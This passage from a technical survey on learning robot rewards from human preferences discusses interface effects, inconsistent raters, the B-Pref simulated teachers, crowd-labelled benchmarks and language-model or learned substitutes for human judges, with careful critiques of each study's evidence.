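Lindner and El-Assady count culture and social norms as part of context, but an interface is easier to vary in an experiment. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) studied how people's preferences changed with the way they watched the same robot. The simulated robot drove to a goal in an open space with boxes and a person standing nearby. Participants watched it in virtual reality (VR) from that person's position, in a video from the same position, and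 in a video from above.

The study included 31 people with an average age of 25. Each person judged the same 25 pairs of routes in all three interfaces, for a total of 2,325 answers. The order of the interfaces was random. People saw the two routes one after the other, could not replay them, and had to choose one.

People gave the same answer 69.2% of the time between VR and the overhead video, 68.6% between VR and the first-person video, and 67.0% between the two videos. When their choice changed, they tended to choose a shorter, straighter route on a flat screen, which sometimes took the robot closer to the human. In VR, they more often accepted a curved route that left more space. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance because they had not controlled how the two routes in a pair differed.

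The agreement rates cannot show how much of the change was due to the interface, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same one. Suppose that each person has a usual answer to every question and gives it with probability $p$, whichever interface they use. Two of their answers then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

With $p=0.81$, this is 69%, so ordinary inconsistency could produce the observed agreement without any effect of the interface. The lack of a tie option probably made answers less consistent, since people who saw no difference had to guess. The shift towards shorter and closer routes is better evidence of an interface effect, because random guesses would not consistently favour one kind of route.

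Participants felt more confident in their judgements in VR than with either video, and 81% ranked VR as the most useful interface for rating the robot. Neither result shows that their answers in VR were closer to what they would want from a real robot beside them.

De Heuvel and colleagues also trained one policy on the answers from each interface, combined with the original task reward. Over 1,000 test runs, the robot trained on VR answers kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the human. The distance was 1.28 metres with answers from the first-person video, 1.20 with the overhead video, and 1.25 without any preferences. The policy trained on first-person video answers took routes of 5.4 metres, compared with 4.9 for the other policies. The distances fit the preferences people had expressed, but repeating the same training can also give a different result, and one policy per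 interface isn't enough to separate that variation from the effect of the answers.

The response options are also part of the interface. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a study that let people express the strength of a preference with a slider. People found the slider slightly harder to use than a choice with a "don't know" option, but the robot learned significantly better from it.

### Answers without a settled preference

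Modelling how preferences vary assumes that people have them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some answers express no preference. They draw on survey research in which people answered political questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and months later gave answers almost unrelated to their first. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

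Their evidence comes from ratings of language models' replies and of requests to such models. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor a harmfulness score of 100 and a reworded version 0. In the dataset of requests, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests.

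These results don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers attributed 57% of 44 inconsistent cases to them, but had chosen those cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. People rating a clip from 0 to 100 also have no fixed reference point, whereas in a comparison they can judge it against a second clip. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better.

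The study contains no data on robots, so it cannot show how often people judge motion without a settled preference. Someone who prefers a walking robot to one that falls over is very likely expressing a real preference. A person comparing two clips of random flailing has much less basis for a preference, which may be why Metcalf and colleagues' crowd agreed so little in its first round. People may also have no settled view of how closely a robot should pass them, and judge by whatever the display makes most noticeable. This would fit the difference between the routes people preferred in VR and on flat screens.

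Random answers largely cancel out when many people judge each pair of clips. In most robot experiments, though, one person judges each pair once, and the software counts a guess as evidence of a preference. Allowing ties and "can't tell" answers would remove some of the guesses. Some people may also favour whichever clip they saw last, so researchers should randomise the order.

Non-attitudes also complicate comparisons with an oracle, because when people have no preference between two clips, the computed label has no human judgement to match and a mismatch doesn't measure the proxy's quality. Researchers could identify such pairs by showing them to the same person twice in the same interface and reversing the order the second time. The same test would help interpret the VR study. If people repeated their own answers 95% of the time within one interface, most of the disagreement between interfaces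 would come from the display, but if they did so only 69% of the time, the agreement rates would be no evidence of an interface effect.

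## B-Pref: simulated teachers with built-in errors

An oracle teacher never guesses, tires or declares a tie. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic, and in 2021 they released B-Pref, a benchmark whose simulated teachers make errors that the researcher sets in advance. They thought human feedback would be ideal but far too slow. A single run on their robot-arm tasks could use 20,000 answers, which would take 17 to 28 hours at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. Using human feedback would also have left them without a known reward function for scoring the robots. B-Pref therefore keeps the proxy reward as the right answer and changes only how the teacher reports it.

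### How a teacher answers

The program receives two clips of equal length, adds up the proxy reward in each, and works through four steps:

1. If both totals fall below a threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip.
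3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, with probabilities from a version of the Bradley-Terry model.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reports the opposite of that preference.

The third step uses the formula

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[G(\sigma^1)-G(\sigma^2)]}},\qquad G(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. As before, $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher-scoring clip. The symbol $\gamma$ usually reduces the weight of later rewards, but here it reduces the weight of earlier ones, to imitate someone who mostly remembers how a clip ended. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight. With $\gamma=1$, every step counts equally.

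Lee and colleagues define six teachers. Oracle makes no errors, and each of the others differs from it in one setting. Suppose the first clip earns rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and the second earns 0, 1 and 1.6, for totals of 3 and 2.6. The table shows how each teacher would answer, with two threshold values chosen for this example.

| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0$, both thresholds 0 | First clip |
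| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | First clip with probability 0.60 |
| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | First clip with probability 0.90 |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}=4$ | None; discards the pair |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}=0.5$ | Tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | Second clip |

Stoc, short for "stochastic", uses the difference of 0.4 between the totals, and $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$ is 0.60. Myopic multiplies the rewards by 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in turn, which gives 2.43 for the first clip and 2.5 for the second. (An appendix to the B-Pref paper prints $\epsilon=0$ for Mistake. That would make it identical to Oracle, so it is almost certainly a misprint.)

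Rewards differ in size from task to task, so a fixed threshold would mean different things on each. In the experiments, Lee and colleagues instead tied both thresholds to the robot's progress:

$$\delta=0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\times\text{average return of the current policy}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip. If the policy earns 100 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 5 points per 50-step clip, and the threshold is 0.5. When the policy improves to 900 points, the threshold rises to 4.5.

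### What Lee and colleagues found

The benchmark has four simulated tasks. In two of them, a robot has to walk: Walker in one and the four-legged Quadruped in the other. A robot arm has to press a button in the third task and sweep a puck into a hole in the fourth. The learner receives positions and speeds instead of camera images, and the rewards give credit for partial progress. Lee and colleagues scored the walking tasks by normalised return and the arm tasks by success rate. They trained ten robots for each condition and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This prevents one outlier from distorting the score, but it can also hide failures in two runs out of ten. An appendix gives the ordinary means.

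B-Pref compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, which learns from the current policy's experience and then discards it. PEBBLE keeps learning from all past experience. To make the comparison fair, both algorithms explored on their own before the first question and chose their questions the same way. PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest lead on the arm tasks. Three of B-Pref's four authors had also created PEBBLE, though they tuned the settings of both algorithms separately for each task.

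Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never contradict the proxy reward, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which sometimes do. Mistake gives only one wrong answer in ten, so these results were a clear warning about methods that researchers had mostly tested with perfect labels.

On Quadruped, Equal and Skip produced better robots than Oracle. Equal probably did better because it avoids forced choices between nearly equal clips, which push the reward model to separate them. Metcalf and colleagues later gave the same explanation for the early success of human ties. Skip's result is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues describe it as skipping clips with similar behaviour, but their algorithm skips pairs in which both clips earn little reward, however different they look.

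The researchers also used Quadruped to compare ways of choosing questions. The robots learned most from questions about pairs for which the reward models' predictions conflicted or a single model's prediction was most uncertain. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible worked no better than choosing at random, and took longer. The Equal teacher marked more of the uncertain pairs as ties, but the robots still learned more from them. This may not hold for people, who often could not tell such clips apart in Hejna and Sadigh's study.

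Changing the timing of the questions brought no large gain in most environments. One schedule started with twice as many questions per session and then decreased the number, while another started with half as many and then increased it.

### Why label smoothing helped so little

Label smoothing is a standard way to make a model less sensitive to wrong labels. It replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. Lee and colleagues tried it on Walker with 500 answers from the Mistake teacher and found only marginal gains over five runs.

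They present this as following Christiano and colleagues, who assumed that 10% of answers are random. The two methods are different, though. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model's prediction, and label smoothing adjusts the label. Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a 99% chance of winning and the teacher mistakenly chooses the second. With the ordinary loss and $\beta=1$, the size of the slope with respect to the reward difference is 0.99. Smoothing the label reduces it only to $0.99-0.05=0.94$, so the wrong answer pulls on the model almost as hard as before. If the prediction allows for 10% random answers, the slope becomes

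$$\frac{0.9\times0.99\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.05}=0.15$$

The disappointing result therefore says little about the earlier method, which might have coped much better with the Mistake teacher.

### Errors computed from a single reward

All six simulated teachers base their preferences on the same proxy reward. If that reward ignores hard landings, so do Stoc, Mistake and Myopic, and so does the finished robot's score. The teachers' errors make the proxy reward harder to recover, but B-Pref doesn't test whether that reward is a good measure of what people want.

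The errors also tend to average out. Over many queries about the example pair, Mistake chooses the better clip 90% of the time and Stoc 60%, so most answers in a large enough set favor the better clip. Myopic gives the same wrong answer every time, but even its errors should partly cancel over a whole dataset. Researchers cut clips from longer recordings, so a stumble falls near the end of some clips and near the start of others. Myopic gives too much weight to late stumbles and too little to early ones, so it has no lasting bias for or against stumbling.

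Lee and colleagues did not fit any of the settings to human answers. They set $\beta$ to 1, $\gamma$ to 0.9 and $\epsilon$ to 0.1 without citing measurements of how often people make such errors. By comparison, the crowd's labels in Metcalf and colleagues' first round differed from the oracle's on 25% to 42% of pairs, partly because of ties.

Fixing $\beta$ causes another problem, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose two 50-step clips of Walker earn 42 and 40 points. Stoc picks the worse one 12% of the time. If an arm task gives rewards ten times as large per step, two 25-step clips that also differ by 5% might earn 210 and 200. Stoc would then pick the worse one about once in 22,000 answers, which makes it practically an oracle on that task. Lee and colleagues adjusted their thresholds for the scale of the rewards, but not $\beta$.

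The moving thresholds may not match people either. Early in training, an average clip might earn 1 point, which makes the threshold 0.1. The Equal teacher would then prefer a clip of flailing worth 1.2 to another worth 1.0. Later, with a threshold of 4.5, it would call a tie between clips of competent walking worth 46 and 42. A person might see no meaningful difference between the flailing robots but notice that one of the competent ones walks slightly better.

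### One error at a time

Lee and colleagues say they tested each error separately to show how much harm it does. They concede that perhaps no single error describes real people exactly, and say a researcher could easily combine several in one teacher.

Combined errors can interact in ways that separate tests don't show. A teacher with $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ would choose the first clip of the example pair 49% of the time if the thresholds were too low to affect the pair. Focusing on the end of each clip nearly cancels the difference between the two, and the random errors bring the choice even closer to 50%. The order of the steps also matters, because with $\delta_{\text{skip}}=4$ the program would discard the pair before any of the other settings had an effect.

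Ties and short memory also combine poorly, because the program uses plain totals to judge ties and weighted totals to judge preferences. If one clip earns rewards of 3, 0 and 0 and another earns 0, 0 and 3, a person who remembers only the ending would clearly prefer the second. A simulated teacher with both features calls it a tie, because both plain totals are 3.

Some human variation needs only a small extension. To imitate fatigue, a researcher could raise $\epsilon$ as training goes on, and to imitate a mixed group of labellers, give each simulated teacher its own settings. Other departures lie outside what the five parameters can express:

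- A viewer may care about something that the reward leaves out, such as a limp or a shaking window frame.
- A viewer may judge a clip by the robot's prospects, as the regret model assumes, and prefer a robot getting up to one about to fall.
- A viewer may hold a false belief, for instance that a dry ledge is slippery, and apply it to every clip that shows the ledge. B-Pref's random errors are independent from one question to the next.
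- A viewer's difficulty depends on what the clips look like. A walk and a series of hops can earn Walker the same reward, so Equal calls them a tie, but nobody would confuse them.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also objects that B-Pref's Equal teacher recognizes every tie and labels it neutral. Non-experts may not notice that two clips are equivalent, and may give an inconsistent preference instead.

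### How studies in 2026 reuse the errors

B-Pref's errors have also been used beyond its original setting of comparisons by a single teacher. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts all five error types to PREC, its method for sorting users into groups. Each user labels single clips as good or bad, and for every label the program picks one of the five error types at random and applies it. A milder version altered 16% of the labels, and a stronger one altered 28%.

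Moving from pairs to single clips changed what some of the errors mean. Skip now deletes labels at random instead of discarding poor clips. It removes 10% of the labels it applies to in the milder version and 25% in the stronger one. This leaves the learner with less data but doesn't imitate a person's reason for skipping. Equal gives a neutral label to clips that score close to 0.5, the threshold between good and bad, so some of the altered labels are uncertain rather than wrong.

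The stochastic error became much stronger. The program now labels a clip with score $S$ as good with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(S-0.5)}}$$

and scores run only from 0 to 1. With $\beta=1$, the milder setting, a clip with a perfect score has just a 62% chance of being called good. The error therefore reverses at least 38% of the labels it applies to, or about 8% of all labels. That is roughly half of the 16% altered in the milder version. The number came from B-Pref, but on this scale it describes someone who is close to guessing.

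PREC kept most of its advantage in both versions. However, the test suits the method because the scripted users make errors independently, so pooling the labels of similar users cancels out many of the errors. Pooling would not do this if the users all misread the same kind of movement.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, used B-Pref's settings to add errors to their simulated comparisons. Their method, CurriPO, trains policies for many users who want different things, such as different running speeds. It starts with users who are easy to satisfy, then uses the resulting policies as starting points for users who are harder to satisfy. In tests with groups of 12 and 100 scripted users on four tasks, CurriPO satisfied users better than all five rival methods in every case, with and without the added errors.

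The errors did not consistently lower CurriPO's scores. In four of the eight combinations of task and group size, its average satisfaction was higher with faulty labels than with perfect ones. On one Cheetah task with 100 users, it scored 0.522 with errors and 0.512 without. With only three runs per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance. The experiment's design may also explain them, because Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it agreed with an oracle on at least 90% of new comparisons. The learner had therefore overcome most of the errors before policy training began. The result shows that CurriPO can work with slightly distorted reward models, but the experiment did not test it with feedback too poor to produce a good one.

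Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, applied simulated errors to another kind of feedback. Their robots learn a range of skills, and a teacher labels each clip with what it shows, such as "running", or marks it as irrelevant. The simulated teacher picks the category with the highest reward and applies its label with a probability that rises with that reward. The researchers then added random mistakes and two kinds of uneven attention. They call a teacher who gives more weight to the end of a clip "amnesic", although B-Pref calls this teacher Myopic, and they use "myopic" for one who gives the end less weight.

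The two kinds of uneven attention had similar effects, perhaps because the clips were only 25 steps long. All the errors did some harm, but 10% wrong labels did much less harm than more than 50%. At the higher level, the skills initially learned were badly damaged. Even these skills improved with further training, but that is weak evidence of robustness to bad feedback because the further training used the task's own reward.

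Hussonnois and colleagues also compared their simulated labels with human ones, which few such studies do. They labelled 400 clips themselves in about 20 minutes, for a simple task in which a point moves around a circular room with four target regions. The human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time. Some of this came from randomness on both sides, but the researchers attributed more of it to near misses. When the point stopped just outside a target region, the simulator rejected the clip, but people often accepted it. None of B-Pref's settings would produce that pattern, because it comes from people and the simulator using different boundaries for success. The skills learned from the two sets of labels still looked alike, so the disagreement apparently did little damage in this easy task.

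### What passing the test establishes

An algorithm that does well with Stoc and Mistake can recover a known reward function despite independent errors of a known size. This result helps a developer check whether a change to the algorithm has made it more fragile. It is much weaker evidence of how the algorithm would do with human teachers, whose errors may follow a pattern.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports results for RIME, the label-correcting method, on the simulated Cheetah. With 40% of labels wrong, the robot reached a return of 309 when the errors were random. When the errors fell on pairs that looked alike and were hard for the reward model to rank, the return was 0.04, so the robot learned practically nothing. At 10%, a more plausible rate for attentive people, the gap was much smaller, with returns of 652 and 562.

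The same study suggests that some algorithms add to a teacher's errors. SURF, which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, often did worst of the four algorithms tested. Li and colleagues suspect that it copies the teacher's mistakes into the new labels. RUNE, which encourages the robot to explore where its reward models disagree, tended to be the most stable, though it has no special defence against wrong labels.

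Failing a B-Pref test doesn't show that an algorithm will fail with real people, either. In Li and colleagues' tests, random errors like the Mistake teacher's hurt performance on Walker more than errors on similar clips did. An algorithm that struggles with the Mistake teacher might therefore do better with careful people, who err mainly when the choice matters little.

Claims based on these tests should be equally specific. Other researchers can check and compare a claim that a method tolerates 10% of labels being reversed at random. Claiming that the method is robust to human error would require evidence about which errors people make, and Li and colleagues leave user studies on that question to future work.

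## Benchmarks with human labels and with learned substitutes for people

B-Pref uses programs as teachers because people would have to answer again for every experiment. Researchers can instead collect human answers once and publish them with the recorded clips, so that later studies train on the same data. These studies mostly use offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from fixed recordings without acting in the environment. Researchers fit a reward model to the answers, use it to score every recorded step, and train the policy on those scores.

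### Crowd labels for 30 tasks

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 crowd workers to label recordings of 30 tasks. The workers were 18 to 45 years old, and none had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. The tasks include walking robots, a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot hand with a hammer, Atari games and simulated driving. The datasets cover more than 15 million time steps but contain far fewer answers, because one comparison of two 100-step clips covers 200 steps. At that clip length, 15 million steps would amount to 75,000 comparisons. Each Atari game has 2,000 comparisons.

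The workers used a web platform that supports five kinds of feedback:

- **Comparative.** The person picks the better of two clips or calls a tie.
- **Attribute.** The person compares two clips separately on several named qualities, such as speed and stride length.
- **Evaluative.** The person rates one clip, for example as good, average or bad.
- **Visual.** The software outlines every object in the image, and the person deselects those that don't matter.
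- **Keypoint.** The person marks the decisive moments, such as picking up the key to a locked door.

Most of the experiments used comparisons. In a smaller experiment, people compared clips of Walker on speed, stride, which leg it favoured, torso height and how human it looked. The resulting policy accepted a target for each quality, and when the researchers changed the targets during a run, the robot's speed and torso height changed as intended. A formula for how human the robot looks would be the hardest to write by hand, but the published curves for this test show only speed and height.

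Each worker received a task description, the standards to apply, and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. Yuan and colleagues also mixed in clips they had already labelled, and discarded work that matched those labels too rarely. They tested these steps on a driving task, a left turn across a junction. With the examples and the filter in place, the crowd's labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. The filter accounts for some of that agreement, because it removes workers who understood the task differently as well as careless ones. The datasets therefore show how workers applied the researchers' standards more than what the workers themselves would have preferred.

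### Crowd labels against computed labels

Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the crowd's labels, on labels computed from the task reward, and directly on the task reward. The table shows average scores on nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. The rows are three offline learning algorithms, and the columns separate two kinds of reward model: a simple network that scores each step separately, and a transformer that can take earlier events into account.

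| | Task reward | Simple network, computed labels | Simple network, crowd labels | Transformer, computed labels | Transformer, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |

With IQL, the most consistent algorithm, the source of the labels made almost no difference. With TD3BC, crowd labels did much worse than computed ones when the reward model was a simple network, but better than them when it was a transformer. Each score averages only three runs per dataset.

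Some of the datasets are weak tests of the labels. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so recordings of an expert can produce a good policy even if the reward model is mediocre. On the Walker recordings that include expert runs, IQL scored between 109 and 112 with every kind of label and with the task reward itself.

On all five Atari games, policies trained on crowd labels had higher average scores than those trained on computed labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people noticed details that a simple reward misses. But the difference is clear only on Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (about 11,300 against 8,200). On the other three games, it is tiny and well within the variation between runs. On Breakout, training on the game's own score produced a much better policy than training on either kind of label, with a score of 79.9.

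The driving tasks give the fairest comparison because the researchers scored them by success rate instead of the reward used to produce the computed labels. Averaged over three tasks, policies succeeded 71% of the time with crowd labels, 63% with computed labels and 70% with a carefully built task reward that combined eight factors. Matching that reward is a good result for people who only had to choose between clips. The task reward did better on two of the tasks, but crowd labels did better on the left turn, with 70% success compared to 53%.

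Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not analyse human irrationality in depth. Their results show how well algorithms learn from filtered crowd labels, but not which mistakes people made, how often they contradicted themselves, or which misjudgements they shared. To learn this, researchers would need repeated answers to the same pairs, collected before anyone was filtered out.

### Smaller sets labelled by experts

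The Preference Transformer and DPPO, two of the methods that Rajaram and colleagues compared with SARA, each came with a smaller collection of human answers. These collections cover locomotion, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks, with 100 to 500 pairs of clips per dataset. Experts compared the clips using criteria they had set in advance. Such criteria make the answers more consistent, but they also make the experts behave more like a program than people who judge freely would. The criteria may also explain CPL's poor result on one of the Walker datasets, as Hejna and colleagues suspected.

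The Preference Transformer release includes both human labels and labels from a script, so researchers can train the same algorithm on each. According to Yuan and colleagues, Preference Transformer found that the two kinds of labels often disagreed. A small set of labels gives only a rough estimate of how often this happens. If people and the script disagree on 25 of 100 pairs, the true rate could easily be from about 17% to 33%. With 2,000 pairs, the uncertainty shrinks to about 2 percentage points either way.

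### What recorded answers leave untested

Published answers work well for comparing algorithms that use the same answers in different ways. They are much less useful for testing which questions an algorithm should ask, because the algorithm can choose only among pairs that somebody has already labelled. The CRED study showed that the choice of questions can determine which algorithm does better with people.

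When a robot is trained on a fixed dataset, nobody corrects its new mistakes. The labels also can't reflect how people become more skilled, lose patience or raise their standards as the robot improves. The Uni-RLHF software supports live teaching, and can pick clips at random, by how much the reward models disagree, or by how recent the behaviour is. But each live session produces new clips and new answers, so it gives up the main advantage of a shared dataset.

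Many studies with human labels still score the policy by the proxy reward, as Yuan and colleagues did for the robots in the table above. Rajaram and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the environment's reward, as a stand-in for agreement with the labellers' criteria. SARA had the highest correlation at every rate of wrong labels. However, a reward model could have a lower correlation because it captured something the labellers wanted that the environment's reward omits. A more direct check would be to test whether the reward model predicts human answers held out from training.

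### Simulating more kinds of feedback

Computed feedback can cover more than comparisons. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, released a software library that generates six kinds from a task's reward function and a set of expert policies trained on it:

- **Ratings.** The library divides the range of clip returns into ten equal intervals and gives each clip a score from 1 to 10. If returns run from 0 to 200, a clip worth 130 gets a 7.
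- **Comparisons.** It prefers the clip with the higher return and leaves out pairs that are nearly equal.
- **Corrections.** It lets an expert policy start from the same state as the clip, and keeps the expert's version if it earns more.
- **Demonstrations.** It presents the expert's clip on its own. In training, the reward model learns to rank it above random behaviour.
- **Descriptions.** It groups similar states and actions into clusters and reports the average reward of each cluster.
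- **Descriptive preferences.** It compares two clusters by their average rewards.

Metz and colleagues tested the six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, with 10,000 pieces per dataset. On three tasks, some kinds of error-free feedback produced policies as good as the experts. On others, such as Ant, all six kinds fell well short of the true reward. The two descriptive kinds generally performed best, although demonstrations did on a swimming task.

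That ranking may not hold when people give the feedback. A computed description gives the learner something close to a piece of the reward function, because it states the exact average reward for a region of states and actions. To provide such a description, a person would have to look at a typical set of joint angles and torques and say how good it is, whereas people comparing clips judge something they can see.

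The library can also add errors to the underlying reward, which makes all six kinds of feedback less reliable together. For ratings, a noise level of 0.1 adds random errors with a standard deviation of about one point on the ten-point scale. For comparisons, the errors fall mostly on clips of similar value, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find realistic noise levels for each kind. One argument for combining kinds of feedback is that each might correct another's biases. For example, a person who demonstrates a task clumsily may still rate it accurately. The six computed kinds cannot correct one another when the reward function omits something, because they all share the omission, as B-Pref's teachers do.

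### Personal preferences scored by rules

In a separate line of work, the robot receives the user's preferences in words. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark for robots that have to do household tasks the way a particular user likes. It contains 312 simulated tasks and 37 preferences. Eight of the preferences concern motion, such as keeping away from the stove, 14 concern technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle, and 15 concern the choice of object or place, such as a liking for dairy products.

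Rules check whether the robot complied. For motion, the software measures quantities such as speed or distance from the stove. For technique, it checks points along the robot's path, and a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, inspects the pictures. For choices, it records which objects the robot handled. Each attempt receives a satisfaction label $d$ of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and the preference score over $N$ attempts is

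$$\text{SA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n d_n$$

where $g_n$ is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it failed.

Separate scores for success and satisfaction show when a robot completes a task but ignores the user's preferences. The model $\pi_{0.5}$, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements, completed every task that came with a preference about technique, but its satisfaction score was 25%. The robot would get that score if every attempt received the second-lowest label, so it doesn't mean that one preference in four was satisfied. Its satisfaction score on motion preferences (24.4%, with 97.5% of tasks completed) fits the same pattern. Training on demonstrations of the preferences gave an average satisfaction score of 82%, but the score fell to 28% when the objects were in a new layout.

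People helped build the benchmark but did not grade the robots in these tests. They demonstrated each new skill once and reviewed samples of the generated demonstrations and their labels, and they initially disagreed about 11.8% of them. In a survey, 15 people rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility and the demonstrations 9.11 for how human they seemed.

The benchmark includes only preferences that can be measured automatically, and its measures can miss part of what a person wants. One version of an instruction asks the robot to put soup and cream cheese in a basket because guests will use them immediately. The rule for this preference measures speed, but a host would presumably also want the robot not to throw the items. Li, Tang and colleagues warn that their metrics cannot represent open-ended, private or highly subjective preferences. They advise against substituting the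 benchmark for human evaluation where safety is at stake or robots serve real users.

### A network that imitates one teacher

A learned substitute is built from people's answers instead of a formula. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to teach agents three computer games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent in a maze. While the agent played, the person rated its behavior on a continuous scale from bad to good by moving a mouse over a window. The software added this rating to the game's own reward, which in the mazes gave little guidance before the agent reached its target.

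Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the person's ratings from the game image and the agent's action. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for ten more minutes. In the maze games, agents trained this way had success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than agents that used the same learning algorithm without human feedback, but in bowling the difference was slight.

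These results show that the combined feedback was useful, but there is little evidence that the network agreed with its teacher. Zhang and colleagues show examples of its predictions on new episodes and judge them by eye. An error rate for each person, measured on ratings the network had not seen, would have shown how closely it imitated them. The improvement in the second ten minutes doesn't establish agreement either, because the agent could also learn from the game's own reward.

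The network always gives the same rating to the same action in the same situation, whereas some of the people in Hilpert and colleagues' study judged a robot by whether it had improved. A network trained on the first ten minutes of feedback might keep giving high ratings to moves that its teacher would by then consider too easy. The network can also learn from feedback matched to the wrong action, because the software used a fixed reaction time of one second in the mazes and two in bowling, based on trials with the researchers themselves. If a participant took two seconds to react in a maze, the network would learn to reward whatever the agent did one second after the move the participant meant to praise.

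Zhang and colleagues report that people who did better on tests of spatial reasoning, reaction time and similar abilities trained better agents. (The printed correlation, 7.522, must be a mistake, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.) A learned substitute that accurately copied a poor teacher would keep teaching poorly for as long as the agent trained.

### A language model as the teacher

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, replaced the teacher with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, works on Meta-World tasks such as opening a drawer, and handles each question as follows:

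1. The software writes out two ten-step clips as text, listing the positions of the gripper, the object and the target.
2. The language model reads the task description and both clips, and says which clip is better.
3. The software asks again with the clips in reverse order, and discards the pair unless the model prefers the same clip both times.
4. The language model writes an imaginary clip that starts from the same state and does the task better. The reward model learns to rank this clip above the better of the two real ones.

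The imaginary clips don't have to be physically possible, because the software uses them only to train the reward model. These clips made the largest difference to the robot's success. Across eight tasks, RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE with an oracle teacher, though it learned more slowly on some.

Tu and colleagues report that, on four tasks, the model matched the oracle on 65% to 72% of the pairs it kept. They compared it only with the oracle, so the study does not show how well the model agrees with people. They suggest that the oracle's forced choices between similar clips explain some of the mismatches.

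The accuracy figures suggest that the model was often guessing. On the button-pressing task, it was right on 63% of pairs without the double check. With the check, it discarded 37% of pairs and was right on 72% of the rest. A judge that knew the answer to 26% of pairs and guessed at random on the others would get nearly the same results. It would be right on 63% of pairs if it answered each once. If it answered each twice, half of its guesses would disagree, so it would discard 37% of pairs and be right on 71% of the rest. Other explanations could produce the same numbers, but under this one, more than half of the labels kept after the check would still be guesses.

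Reversing the order removes answers that depend on which clip came first, but not misjudgements that the model makes in either order. The text also contains only positions and how far the gripper is open, so the model cannot take a drawer's rattling into account. Its standard for a well-opened drawer comes from its training, not from the robot's user. A larger model, GPT-4o, was more accurate and rated more pairs as ties, at about 20 times the price.

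### Testing automatic judges on real robots

To find out whether an automatic judge agrees with people, researchers need human judgements of the same behaviour. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, used RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run different policies on real robot arms and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They tested three reward models that watch a video, read the task instruction and give a reward for each frame:

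- **GVL** asks a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to analyse the frames and score them. It needs no training on robots.
- **Dopamine** is a vision-language model that its creators trained further to predict how far a task has progressed.
- **ReWind** learned from recordings of successful robots and from artificial failures, which its training method makes by altering successful recordings.

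The researchers added up the rewards for each attempt and checked how often the totals ranked two attempts as the human evaluator had. The models agreed with the evaluator on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% when it involved tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. In one of the team's own videos, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl that it had been told to avoid, and all three models kept raising the reward as the lid approached the table. The models seem to have learned to recognize progress, but not what makes people reject an attempt.

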